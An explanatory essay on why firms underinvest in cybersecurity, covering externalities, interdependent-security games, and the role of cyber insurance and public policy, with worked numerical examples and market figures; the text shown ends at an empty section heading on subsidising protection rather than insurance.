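# Correlated cyber risk and public policy: why firms underinvest in security, and what insurance and regulation can do about it

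## Security spending, insurance and shared risk: the basic ideas

Cyber risk is the risk of loss from a computer system failure, whether caused by an attack or an accident. Economists study how much firms spend to prevent such losses, whether they spend enough, and how that spending changes when they can buy insurance. Economists asked the same questions about fire, theft and illness before the internet existed. Computer networks are a harder case for two reasons. First, an attacker who gets into one firm can often reach others, so a firm's security affects people who have no say in it. Second, a single event can cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day, which makes those losses hard to insure.

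### Whose losses a firm counts

A managed service provider looks after other firms' computers. Suppose one holds the administrator passwords of 40 customers, so an intruder who gets into its systems can get into theirs. In this invented example, the chance of such a breach is 5 per cent a year. A breach would cost the provider $2 million in repairs and lost contracts, and it would cost each customer $500,000 in stopped work, or $20 million across all 40. A stricter login system would cost $150,000 a year and cut the chance of a breach to 2 per cent. That reduction is worth only $60,000 a year to the provider (three per cent of $2 million), so it makes financial sense for the provider not to buy the system, even though the reduction is worth $660,000 a year to the provider and its customers together.

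The customers' $20 million is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that a firm's choice brings to others and that the firm does not count. The provider counts the contracts it expects to lose, but it ignores its customers' stopped work unless a contract or a court makes it pay. A planner who counted everyone's costs would buy the login system. The socially optimal level of protection or cover is the level such a planner would choose. Firms underinvest when their self-protection (spending that makes a breach less likely) is below the level that minimises the total cost to all firms.

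This sense of underinvestment is narrower than the everyday one. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, written for an association of insurance companies, also hold that many firms underinvest, but they point to reused passwords and unpatched software. They cite an estimate that simple measures could have prevented more than 94 per cent of data breaches in 2024. Neglecting such measures may well be poor management, but it does not by itself show an externality. A firm can neglect a cheap fix that would have saved it far more than it cost, and even a firm that makes every security investment that pays for itself can leave its customers exposed. Their figures on suppliers are more relevant to the provider's case. Intrusions through outside IT and technology companies caused 23.3 per cent of all cyber incidents in 2024, up from 10.9 per cent in 2020.

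### Self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a breach, for example on firewalls or staff training. Self-insurance is spending that reduces the loss if a breach happens, and backups are the standard example. Market insurance is a contract under which the firm pays a premium and an insurer pays the firm after a loss. Ihori and McGuire, who apply these distinctions to whole countries in *National Adversity* (2008), credit Ehrlich and Becker with drawing them first.

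An accident in July 2024 shows why the size of a loss should be considered separately from its likelihood. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Pain and Romanosky recount that a fix was available within hours and most firms recovered quickly, but Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. Delta's own firewalls could not have made CrowdStrike's mistake less likely, but a faster recovery would have reduced its loss.

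With both self-insurance and market insurance, a firm gives up money in years without an incident to have more in a year with one. They are therefore substitutes, meaning that more of one leads a firm to choose less of the other. Market insurance and self-protection can be substitutes or complements, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If they are complements, more of one leads a firm to choose more of the other.

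In the notation of Healthcare Economist, a blog that explains the 1972 paper, the probability of a loss is p(e), which falls as spending on self-protection, e, rises. An actuarially fair premium equals the expected payout, so full cover against a loss of L costs p(e) × L, and the firm's total cost is e + p(e) × L. If the premium reflects the firm's actual protection, the firm will keep spending until the last dollar of self-protection lowers the premium by exactly one dollar.

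For this to work, self-protection must be observable, meaning that the insurer can verify it and write it into the contract. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, a fully insured firm gains nothing by protecting itself, and e falls to zero. This is the extreme form of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection is a different problem that arises before the contract is signed. When the insurer cannot tell firms apart, the riskier ones tend to buy more cover.

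Ehrlich and Becker showed in 1972 that insurance can lead a firm to invest more in self-protection than it would without insurance. Insurance narrows the gap between a good year and a bad one, which weakens the firm's reason to prevent a loss. This problem, known as moral hazard, was already familiar. But a premium that falls as protection rises gives the firm a new reason to protect itself, and this effect can be larger than the first.

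For example, imagine a firm worth $12 million that faces a 40 per cent chance of losing $10 million, and could lower that chance to 28 per cent by spending $1 million on security. The spending is worthwhile on average because it reduces the expected loss by $1.2 million. But if an uninsured firm buys the security and suffers the breach anyway, it has $1 million left instead of $2 million. A cautious owner may fear that outcome enough not to buy the security, and an owner with logarithmic utility, a common textbook model of caution, would not buy it. Full insurance at a fair premium removes this risk. The firm then buys the security because doing so lowers its premium from $4 million to $2.8 million, which more than covers the $1 million spent.

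With smaller odds, the result can reverse. Suppose the chance of a loss is 5 per cent and $250,000 of security would cut it to 3 per cent. The same owner buys the security when uninsured, because a lower chance of near-ruin is worth more to that owner than the $200,000 it saves on average. Once insured, the owner declines, because the premium would fall by only $200,000. Insurance may therefore raise or lower self-protection even when the insurer sees everything the firm does. In either case, full cover at a fair and responsive premium brings the firm to the level of security that minimises its own expected costs.

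Forty years later, Ehrlich returned to the point in *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), which treats self-insurance and self-protection as alternatives to buying cover. A passage reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* calls self-insurance "intrinsically a substitute" for market insurance, while self-protection can be a substitute or a complement, depending on whether insurers monitor it and reward it with lower premiums. Ehrlich and Yin thought such rewards unlikely for ordinary health policies. Some of the earliest cyber policies came closer to linking insurance with monitored self-protection. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, describe a 1998 package from the insurer Cigna and two technology companies whose buyers also had to purchase security assessment and monitoring. How much insurers can observe today is a disputed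 empirical question.

Even perfect observation would not help the service provider's customers. If the provider is fully insured for its own $2 million loss at a fair premium, installing the login system lowers its premium by $60,000 but still costs $150,000. The premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay out, which does not include the customers' $20 million loss. In the notation above, the insured provider adds protection until one more dollar of it saves a dollar of L, while a planner would continue until one more dollar saved a dollar of L and everyone else's losses combined. If customers could recover their losses from the provider, its liability cover would have to include them, and the premium cut would rise to $660,000.

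All this also assumes that an insured firm gets back what it lost. Firms have an imperfect ability to prove loss, meaning that they cannot document all of a loss well enough to be paid for it. A firm can easily produce the bill for rebuilding a server, but it will find it much harder to show the sales it lost because customers stopped trusting it.

### Interdependent security and correlated risk

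Security is interdependent when one firm's self-protection changes another firm's breach probability. This is true of the provider and its customers, and it was true of the firms exposed to Code Red and Nimda in 2001 and Slammer in 2003. These were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, so each firm that secured its machines removed a source of infection for the rest. Nobody pays a firm for protecting others in this way, and Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal used a simple game to show that its neighbours' weak security can also reduce its own reason to invest. Majuca and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the investment of others.

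Correlated risk is the tendency of many firms to suffer losses at the same time, through contagion or a common cause. It can exist without interdependence, where one firm's security affects another firm's risk. The CrowdStrike update, a common cause, could disable computers at both an airline and a hospital that had no dealings with each other, because both ran the same software. Nothing the hospital spent on security would have changed the airline's chances of losing its computers. A worm creates both correlation and interdependence, which is probably why writers so often confuse the two.

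The literature does not use terms for these risks consistently. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) calls a risk "systematic" if it comes from a vulnerability that many firms share and "systemic" if it comes from contagion or from firms' strategic responses to one another, and it speaks of interdependence in both cases. Some papers use "correlated" for both. The difference matters because contagion and strategic responses distort how much firms choose to spend on security, while a shared vulnerability may leave each firm's incentives unchanged and affect the insurer instead.

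Correlated losses increase the capital an insurer needs, even when the expected payout stays the same. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected payout is $10 million a year and the fair premium is $10,000 a firm, whatever the cause of the losses. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely get more than twenty. If the only possible cause is a flaw in one program that all 1,000 firms run, the insurer will get no claims in 99 years out of 100 and will owe $1 billion in the remaining year. It therefore needs access to $1 billion and has to charge for that capital.

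Accumulation risk is an insurer's exposure to many claims from one event. Home insurers can reduce it by limiting how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast, but cyber losses have no such simple geographical boundary, as Awiszus and colleagues point out. Three companies run over 60 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. One proposed answer is a public backstop, a government promise to pay part of insured losses above a set level.

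### The market today

A cyber policy today usually combines first-party cover, for the firm's own losses (such as interrupted business and the cost of restoring data), with third-party cover, for claims others bring against it. In 1998 one of the first policies paid at most $20,000 per incident. Premiums worldwide had reached about $16 billion by 2025, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013, according to Pain and Romanosky, and about two thirds came from North America. Growth has slowed. The reinsurer Swiss Re puts it at 5 per cent a year since 2022 and expects premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026).

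These sums are small compared with the losses. Currat and colleagues give estimates of the annual global cost of cyber incidents ranging from about $1 trillion to above $10 trillion, and put the insured share at about 1 per cent. That share is consistent only with costs near the bottom of the range, because 1 per cent of $10 trillion would be $100 billion, several times the total premiums that insurers collect. If the higher estimates are right, insurance covers far less than 1 per cent of losses.

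Large firms buy most readily. In North America and Europe, on Swiss Re figures that Pain and Romanosky reproduce, take-up by annual revenue is:

| Size of firm | Share buying cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 60–70% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| Below $10 million | 5–10% |

Some firms may go without insurance because they already protect themselves well enough. Ehrlich and Yin give effective self-insurance and self-protection as a reason to buy no cover at all. This does not obviously describe small firms, 35 per cent of which told the World Economic Forum that their cyber resilience was inadequate.

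The fullest national figures come from the United States, where the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of the state regulators, publishes a yearly survey. The previous edition of NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* explains that the data come from a form US insurers file on their premiums and claims, with separate figures for foreign insurers that sell into the country. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports from the 2026 edition that premiums rose 3.5 per cent to $9.46 billion in 2025. US insurers alone received 56,323 claims, up 20 per cent, and had 5.84 million policies in force, up 33 per cent.

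The last figure makes the market look larger than it is. Most of the policies are endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another business policy, and they bring in only about 4 per cent of premium (Hemenway, 2026, *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*). The growth in premiums is also doubtful. The rating agency AM Best judged the US total basically flat after allowing for one insurer's transfer of business from an offshore company to the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

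The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to pay claims, rose from 48.7 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2025, while prices kept falling. Buyers as a group therefore paid nearly $1.90 in 2025 for each dollar of claims. Part of the difference covers the cost of running the business, and part covers the cost of holding capital against a year like the hundredth one in the example above. A single year's ratio cannot show whether premiums are fair, because in a year without such an event, even a premium that was too low could far exceed claims.

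### Where the views part

Some economists hold that insurance alone cannot correct underinvestment because, as the service provider's case suggests, a premium reflects the policyholder's losses but not the losses of others. Others think insurers can correct it by inspecting firms and setting premiums according to what they find. Majuca and colleagues took this view early, calling cyber insurance "a powerful tool to align market incentives". Pain and Romanosky treat insurance and security spending as complements, but concede that insurers still have limited information about their clients' systems. Still others deny that underinvestment is the general rule. For instance, an attacker who finds one firm well defended may turn to a weaker one. The first firm's protection then harms other firms, and it may spend too much on security.

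The remaining view is that only government can cover the largest shared losses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told the US Treasury that private reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy) cannot remove the limits on cyber cover, and it asked for a federal programme (FDD, 2026). It also argued that cyber insurance is not improving firms' security. One could accept the case for a federal programme and still believe that insurers make firms safer, although an insurer that expects the government to pay for the worst years may have less reason to inspect firms' security.

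## Why one firm's weak security lowers another's reason to invest

Each of the service provider's 40 customers can also pay for its own security. Suppose one customer has a 10 per cent chance a year of a direct attack that would cost it $500,000, and could buy protection that removes this risk. If that were its only risk, the protection would be worth $50,000 a year. But the provider has a 5 per cent chance a year of a breach that would cost the customer the same $500,000, and in such a year the customer's own protection saves it nothing. This lowers the value of the protection to $47,500. If the provider bought the stricter login system and cut its own risk to 2 per cent, the customer's protection would be worth $49,000.

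A provider's weak security reduces what its customer gains by protecting itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this effect as a game, with airline baggage as its main example. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb at Malta. The bag travelled through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it, and destroyed Pan Am flight 103, as Heal and Kunreuther recount in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*. Pan Am could have searched every bag its own passengers checked in and still lost the plane. Computer networks have a similar structure.

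### The two-firm game

Two identical firms decide at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to invest in self-protection at a cost of c. A breach costs a firm L. A firm that does not invest has a probability p of a breach from a direct attack, and there is a probability q that a breach will spread from it to the other firm. Investing removes both risks but does not stop a breach that spreads from the other firm. The firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average cost. A firm that has already suffered a breach loses nothing more from a second one.

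The table gives each firm's expected cost, first in symbols and then in numbers. The numbers use Kunreuther and Heal's values of p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, with their security investment cost of 95 and then with a higher one of 150.

| Who invests | Cost to A | Cost to B | A and B if c = 95 | A and B if c = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | c | c | 95 and 95 | 150 and 150 |
| Only A | c + qL | pL | 295 and 100 | 350 and 100 |
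| Only B | pL | c + qL | 100 and 295 | 100 and 350 |
| Neither | pL + (1 − p)qL | pL + (1 − p)qL | 280 and 280 | 280 and 280 |

If B invests, A either pays c to invest or expects to lose pL, so it invests when c is below pL. If B does not invest, A's expected cost is c + qL if it invests and pL + (1 − p)qL if it doesn't. Subtracting qL from both shows that A now invests only when c is below pL − pqL, or pL(1 − q). The threshold falls by pqL because A's spending saves nothing in the cases where both breaches would have struck it.

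With these numbers, pL is 100 and pL(1 − q) is 80. Below a cost of 80, investing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Above 100, neither firm invests. Between 80 and 100 there are two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that neither firm can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one of them both firms invest, and in the other neither does. (In 2002 Kunreuther and Heal wrote this middle condition with its two limits reversed, which no value of c could satisfy.)

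### Coordination failure and plain externality

When investing costs 95, the firms can end up in either equilibrium. Both would be better off if both invested, because each would then pay 95 instead of losing an expected 280. But a firm that invests alone has an expected cost of 295, so if each expects the other not to invest, neither will. A credible promise to invest could solve this coordination failure, because a firm that is sure the other will invest saves 5 by investing too. Nobody would then have to pay or punish either firm to keep it investing.

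At a cost of 150, the same promise would not lead either firm to invest. Both would be better off if both invested, paying 150 each instead of 280. But once B has invested, A can save 50 by not investing, since its own expected loss is only 100. The same is true for B. Here the externality alone causes the underinvestment. When B is already protected, A's investment saves A 100 and B 200, but A ignores B's savings. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated.

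A planner who counted both firms' costs would have them both invest at any cost below 280. Underinvestment is therefore possible when the cost is between 80 and 100 and certain when it is between 100 and 280. Kunreuther and Heal drew the same distinction in a revised version of the paper later in 2002, published in 2003. In a coordination failure, each firm would gladly pay if it knew that the other was paying, so neither is free-riding, though discussions of cyber risk often use that term for both problems.

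### Two assumptions behind the result

The link between the firms' choices depends on the assumption that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If it could suffer both breaches in full, its expected cost when neither firm invested would be pL + qL, and it would invest whenever c was below pL, whatever the other firm did. The externality would remain, but one firm's weak security would no longer reduce the other's reason to invest. The assumption fits losses that a firm cannot suffer twice, such as bankruptcy or the publication of its customer records, much better than it fits a series of short outages.

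Kunreuther and Heal defended the assumption partly by arguing that the probabilities are too low for a second disaster to be worth considering. They may be right, but low probabilities also make the effect small when there are only two firms. An unprotected neighbour reduces a firm's incentive to invest by a fraction q. If q is 1 per cent, the firm will still invest at any cost up to 99 per cent of pL.

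The other important assumption is that a firm's protection does not block a breach from the other firm. Kunreuther and Heal reasoned that a computer's defenses block outsiders but not other machines on its internal network. A vaccine, by contrast, protects a person from infection whatever the source. If everyone else has been vaccinated, one more person has little reason to get the vaccine.

The same reversal would occur in the two-firm game if protection worked like a vaccine. Investing would save a firm 280 if its neighbour were unprotected, but only 100 if its neighbour were protected. If protection cost 150, one firm would invest and the other would free-ride. A firm that cuts its supplier's access to its systems gets some of this kind of protection. Whether weak security elsewhere discourages a firm from investing therefore depends on the kind of security it is considering.

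### More than two firms

The number of firms matters much more in computer networks than it does for airlines. A bomb can destroy only one plane. With n airlines, the bomb that an unprotected airline passes on has an equal chance of reaching each of the other n − 1, so any particular airline receives it with probability q/(n − 1). If none of the others has invested, the expected loss they impose on an airline that has invested is

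X = L × {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)}.

Investing is then dominant if c is below p(L − X). As n grows, X approaches L(1 − e^(−q)), where e is about 2.718. Even if q were 1, this would be only 63 per cent of L. With q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, X is 200 for two airlines, about 183 for ten and about 181 for a very large number. (Kunreuther and Heal printed 18.4 for ten airlines in the working paper. That is roughly p times the right figure, and their threshold of 81.6 is almost correct.)

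A computer virus, by contrast, can damage every machine it reaches. Each unprotected machine can infect a given machine with the full probability q, however many others there are, so X becomes L × [1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)], which approaches L as the network grows. A machine must catch a virus before it can pass it on, so q cannot be larger than p. The next table therefore uses the revised paper's values, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, again with a loss of 1,000. It shows the cost below which a firm would invest even if nobody else did.

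| Number of firms | Airlines | Computer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |
| No limit | 181 | 0 |

In a large network, "nobody invests" is an equilibrium at almost any positive cost. "Everybody invests" is also an equilibrium as long as the cost is below pL, which is 200 here whatever the size of the network. A large network can therefore be fully protected or not protected at all, with the same technology at the same price. The difference between the two outcomes is also larger than with two firms, because when nobody invests, each firm in a network of ten expects to lose about 690, compared with 280 in a network of two.

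Even when q is small, the effect can be large if a firm has many unprotected neighbours. If q is 1 per cent, a firm with one such neighbour loses 1 per cent of its incentive to invest, while a firm with 99 loses 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that the 99 threats are independent and that each has a route into the firm. Few firms have open connections to so many others, although a supplier that serves them all may create such routes.

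### When a few firms can bring in the rest

If all firms are identical, they all make the same choice in equilibrium. In *You Only Die Once* (2003), Heal and Kunreuther let risks and costs differ between firms. They found that persuading one firm or a small group to invest can sometimes lead all the others to invest. This is called tipping, and they call a group that can cause it a critical coalition.

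In one of their examples, three computers share a network and each infected machine loses 1,000. Computers 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance of direct infection and the same chance of infecting the rest. Computer 3 has a 50 per cent chance of infecting the rest. Protection costs 85 for each of the first two. While computer 3 is unprotected, computer 1 has a 55 per cent chance of being infected by the other two, so protecting it is worth only 45 (10 per cent of the 450 left after an expected loss of 550 from those infections). Once computer 3 is protected, that chance falls to 10 per cent and protecting computer 1 is worth 90. This is more than the 85 it costs, so its owner invests, as does the owner of computer 2 for the same reason.

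Investment can also spread in steps, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If protecting computer 2 cost 95, its owner would not invest when only computer 3 was protected, because protection would be worth only 90. Once computer 1 was also protected, it would be worth 100, and the owner of computer 2 would invest.

Whether the change lasts depends on what it costs to protect computer 3, which Heal and Kunreuther did not specify. Suppose computer 3 also has a 50 per cent chance of direct infection. Protecting it is then worth 405 to its owner while the others are unprotected, and 500 once they are protected. If protection costs 450, a temporary payment is enough, because the owner will want to keep the protection after the others have joined. If it costs 600, the owner will drop it when the payments stop, and the other two will then drop theirs. Tipping can permanently solve a coordination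 failure, but if the key firm's problem is a plain externality, somebody has to keep paying or compelling it.

A critical coalition is a group of firms whose investment in security would lead all the others to invest. If each firm is equally likely to infect every other, the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms that impose the largest expected losses on the rest. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther add that this coalition is also the cheapest. Both results suggest that policy should start with large, well-connected firms.

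In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz tested this idea using 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002. From passengers' changes of airline, they estimated how often 122 carriers transferred bags to one another. In their simulation, the smaller carriers invested fully in security, while the largest, which receive the most transferred bags, did not invest at all. When they forced the three largest to invest, all the others eventually did too.

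Kearns and Ortiz used real transfers in this simulation but had no data on costs or direct risks, so they gave every carrier a 1 per cent direct risk and a security cost equal to 0.9 per cent of the loss. Tipping was possible under these assumptions because the cost was 90 per cent of pL, which meant every carrier would invest if the others did. If security had cost more than pL, forcing three carriers to invest would not have led the rest to follow.

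In the laboratory experiments reported in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007), groups very often failed to coordinate when everyone chose at once. They did better when players could decide the order in which they moved, and also when the largest single threat was one that players could prevent by their own investment.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, gave students 30 cents a round and let them pay 4 cents for a lower chance of losing 24 cents. In groups of seven, paying was the better bet only if at least five of the other six also paid. Across all versions of this game, groups reached an equilibrium, with either everyone or no one paying, in only about 3 per cent of the early rounds. Students who had not paid and then suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to pay in the next round. But they were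 no more likely to pay after a round in which paying would have been the better bet.

Shafran also compared two subsidies. Halving the price for everyone raised the share who paid by about 26 percentage points. Treating two of the seven as certain to pay, as if they had a full subsidy, raised the share among the other five by only about 6 points, which was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between groups. This counts against subsidising a few firms and waiting for the rest to follow. But the experiment did not fully test tipping, because two payers were too few to form a critical coalition. Each of the other five still needed three of the remaining four to pay before paying became worthwhile. The narrower subsidy was also cheaper, at 8 cents a round compared with as much as 14.

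### Total effort, weakest link and best defender

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each firm suffers its own breaches. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian looked instead at several people or firms whose efforts protect one shared system. He took three cases from earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and illustrated them with city walls. In the first, safety depends on total effort, as when everyone helps to build one wall. In the second, it depends on the weakest link, as when attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point. In the third, it depends on the best defender, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

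Suppose two firms share a system that is worth 10 to firm A and 5 to firm B. Each unit of effort costs either firm 1, and the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is, depending on the case, the sum of the two firms' efforts, the lower of the two or the higher of the two. Choosing alone, A would want to reduce the chance of failure to 10 per cent and B to 20 per cent.

| Safety depends on | Who free-rides | Chance of success when firms choose alone | Planner's choice |
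|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | B | 90% | 93% |
| Weakest link | Nobody | 80% at most | 87% |
| Best defender | Whichever firm does not act | 90% or 80% | 93% |

When success depends on total effort, A does all the work. Once A has brought the chance of success to 90 per cent, B has no reason to add anything. In general, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free-ride on it. Total effort is still too low, because A ignores the system's value to B. If more identical firms join, their total effort stays the same but the planner would choose more, so the shortfall grows.

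When security depends on the weakest link, a firm cannot free-ride, because the system can be no safer than its own effort makes it. Each firm will match the other's effort but not exceed it, since the extra effort would be wasted. The firm with the lower ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the limit on both firms' effort. Any lower level that both firms expect, including zero, is also an equilibrium, so they face the same kind of coordination problem as in Kunreuther and Heal's game. If the firms are identical and reach the best equilibrium, they do not underinvest.

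Varian treated the best-defender case as equivalent to total effort, with A again doing everything. But B could end up doing everything instead. If B has already raised the chance of success to 80 per cent, A cannot add to B's work and would have to build a higher wall from scratch. That would cost A about 2.3 and gain it only 1, so A free-rides and the system stays at B's lower level.

The effect of moving in turn also depends on the game. In the weakest-link game, if the second firm can see what the first did, the firms always reach the best equilibrium. Groups in the experiment by Hess and colleagues likewise did better when players moved in turn. In the total-effort game, the first firm can choose to do nothing and leave the work to a firm that cares less, so reliability stays the same or falls.

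Real networks combine these cases. An intruder looking for one unpatched machine creates a weakest-link problem, but when a group of firms all use the same free software, only one of them needs to find and fix a flaw. Kunreuther and Heal's game is closer to the weakest-link case, because protection is worth more to a firm when others have it too.

### What the model leaves out

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a firm either invests in security or does not, whereas a real firm can buy a little more or a little less. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) has a version with degrees of investment, in which two players protect a common system that stays safe if at least one player's safeguard works. Suppose safety is worth 50 to each of two firms, and a safeguard that works with probability x costs 50x². Each firm will choose a probability of one third, while a planner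 would choose one half. Firms still underinvest, but in this version a neighbour's weak security raises a firm's reason to invest. A firm that plans for the worst and assumes the other will do nothing chooses one half, so two such firms reach the planner's level.

The basic game also leaves out self-insurance, which *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds as a separate choice in Varian's three cases. The game fixes the probabilities p and q, so an attacker does not move on to a weaker firm when one firm improves its security. Most later work on such games still assumes that each firm acts alone, but *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that firms do cooperate on security in practice.

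The firms in the basic game are risk-neutral, and the game includes no insurance contract. A risk-neutral firm gains nothing from insurance at an actuarially fair premium, so we cannot use the basic game to determine whether buying insurance would make a firm protect itself more or less.

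## Why a better insurance market may not be enough

*Cyber Insurance and IT Security Investment* (Ögüt, Menon and Raghunathan, 2005) models firms that can buy insurance as well as protection. The firms are risk-averse, meaning that they would pay more than the average loss to avoid a gamble. *Cyber Security Risk Management* (2011), by the same researchers, adds that a firm may be unable to prove its loss and that an insurer may be unable to see how well a firm protects itself.

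*Cyber Security Risk Management* concludes that firms buy too little self-protection and too little insurance when risks are correlated and losses are hard to prove. The right government response depends on whether insurers can verify a firm's protection. If they can, insurance and protection are complements, and a subsidy on protection, but not one on insurance, can bring both to the socially optimal level. If they can't, the two are substitutes, and the government should tax premiums. The paper finds that these results hold whether or not the insurance market is perfectly competitive, so reforming the market would not be enough.

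### Two firms and an insurer

Two identical firms each decide how much to spend on self-protection and how much cover to buy. A firm that spends z has a probability p(z) of a breach from a direct attack, and each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the dollar before. A direct breach at one firm spreads to the other with probability q. A firm can suffer the loss, L, only once, so its total probability of a breach is

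B = p(z) + [1 − p(z)] × q × p(z′),

where z′ is the other firm's spending. The risks have the same structure as in Kunreuther and Heal's two-choice game, but a firm can now buy a little more protection or a little less.

An insurer charges (1 + λ) × B for each dollar of cover. The markup, λ, pays for its running costs, capital and profit. In a perfectly competitive market λ is zero and the premium is actuarially fair.

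This is the 2005 model as Shim (2010) restates and extends it in the doctoral thesis *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*. The derivations below are reconstructed from that version, not copied from the 2011 proofs. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these works.

*Cyber Security Risk Management* describes the risks as correlated. In the two-firm model, they are correlated because breaches spread between firms, and this spread causes underinvestment. A common cause such as the CrowdStrike update would also make risks correlated, but it would not cause underinvestment.

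### What a firm spends and what a planner would choose

Suppose that a firm spending z dollars on protection has a probability p(z) = 0.2e^(−z/20) of a direct breach. The probability is 20 per cent with no spending, and every 14 dollars spent halves it. A breach causes a loss of 1,000 dollars and spreads with probability 0.5. This example leaves out risk aversion, which creates the demand for cover, so it can show how a given contract changes a firm's spending on protection, but not how much cover the firm would want.

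One more dollar of spending lowers the chance of a direct breach by p/20, which saves the firm 1,000 × p/20 × (1 − 0.5p) on average. The factor (1 − 0.5p) is the chance that no breach arrives from the neighbour, since the dollar saves nothing if one does. The firm stops spending when the saving falls to one dollar, which happens when p is about 2.0 per cent and z is about 46.

At that point, another dollar would also save the neighbour about 49 cents. A planner counts this, and continues until the two firms' savings together fall to one dollar:

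1,000 × p/20 × (1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 × p) = 1.

At the solution, p is about 1.3 per cent and z is about 54. Each firm's total chance of a breach, including one that spreads from the other firm, falls from 3.0 per cent to 2.0 per cent.

A firm's spending here depends very little on its neighbour's. If the neighbour spent nothing, the firm would spend 44 instead of 46. There is only one equilibrium, so the remaining problem is the externality, not a coordination failure that a promise or a temporary payment could solve.

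A higher q makes the externality worse, mostly by raising the socially optimal level of investment. As q rises from zero to one, that level climbs from 46 to 60, while each firm's own choice falls only from 46.1 to 45.6. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) reports that the 2005 paper found that interdependence reduces firms' incentive to invest. That is true in this example too, but the effect on how much firms spend is small.

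### When the insurer can see protection

Suppose the firm can now buy full cover at a fair premium that falls as its protection rises. The premium replaces its average loss, so the firm still spends 46.

As with the service provider, the premium leaves out other firms' losses, so a better market doesn't close the gap. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, reach the same verdict, calling cyber insurance "ineffective" against the inefficiency that interdependence causes. (A single insurer that covered both firms would pay both firms' claims and could price the spread between them.)

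A more competitive market can even lower protection. In the version that Shim sets out, the firm's spending satisfies

−p′(z) = 1 / [(1 + λ) × (1 − q × p(z)) × L],

where −p′(z) is the fall in the chance of a direct breach from one more dollar. A markup of 50 per cent therefore has the same effect on protection as a loss 50 per cent larger. In the example, it would raise spending to about 54, which happens to be what the planner wants. As competition removes the markup, spending falls back to 46. (The formula rests on an approximation that is less accurate when the firm leaves much of its loss uninsured, but the direction does not depend on it.)

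It would be a mistake to conclude that expensive insurance is good policy. The markup also makes firms buy less cover, and a risk-averse firm that keeps part of its risk is worse off for it. In Shim's version the part of the loss that a firm leaves uninsured is approximately

λ / [r × (1 + λ) × (1 − B)],

where r measures risk aversion. If there is no markup, nothing is left uninsured, however easily breaches spread. This version of the model can explain why firms buy too little cover from an expensive insurer, but not why they would do so in a perfectly competitive market.

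### How unprovable losses reduce cover

Losses that a firm cannot prove are the missing reason. The model can include them in at least two ways. One is to assume that the firm can document only part of every loss, and another is to assume that some claims fail altogether. The difference matters because a firm whose claim fails altogether is worse off than if it had never bought insurance.

Suppose one claim in five fails for lack of proof, and the premium is fair, so it is four fifths of what it would be if every claim succeeded. A firm whose claim fails bears the whole loss on top of the premium. Buying more cover raises the premium and makes that worst outcome slightly worse, so a cautious firm insures only part of its potential loss.

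How far the firm stops short of full cover depends on the chance of a breach. A firm that would pay up to 717 to escape an even chance of losing 1,000 (r = 0.002) buys cover of about 981 against a loss of 1,000 if its chance of a breach is 3 per cent, and about 987 if the chance is 2 per cent. Better protection makes the worst outcome less likely, so the firm is willing to insure more. This is one way protection and insurance can be complements even at a fair price, and it explains why a firm that protects itself too little would also insure too little.

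Cutting the chance of a breach by a third increases the cover the firm buys by less than 1 per cent. Better security alone is therefore unlikely to make the insurance market much larger through this channel.

### Why subsidise protection and not insurance

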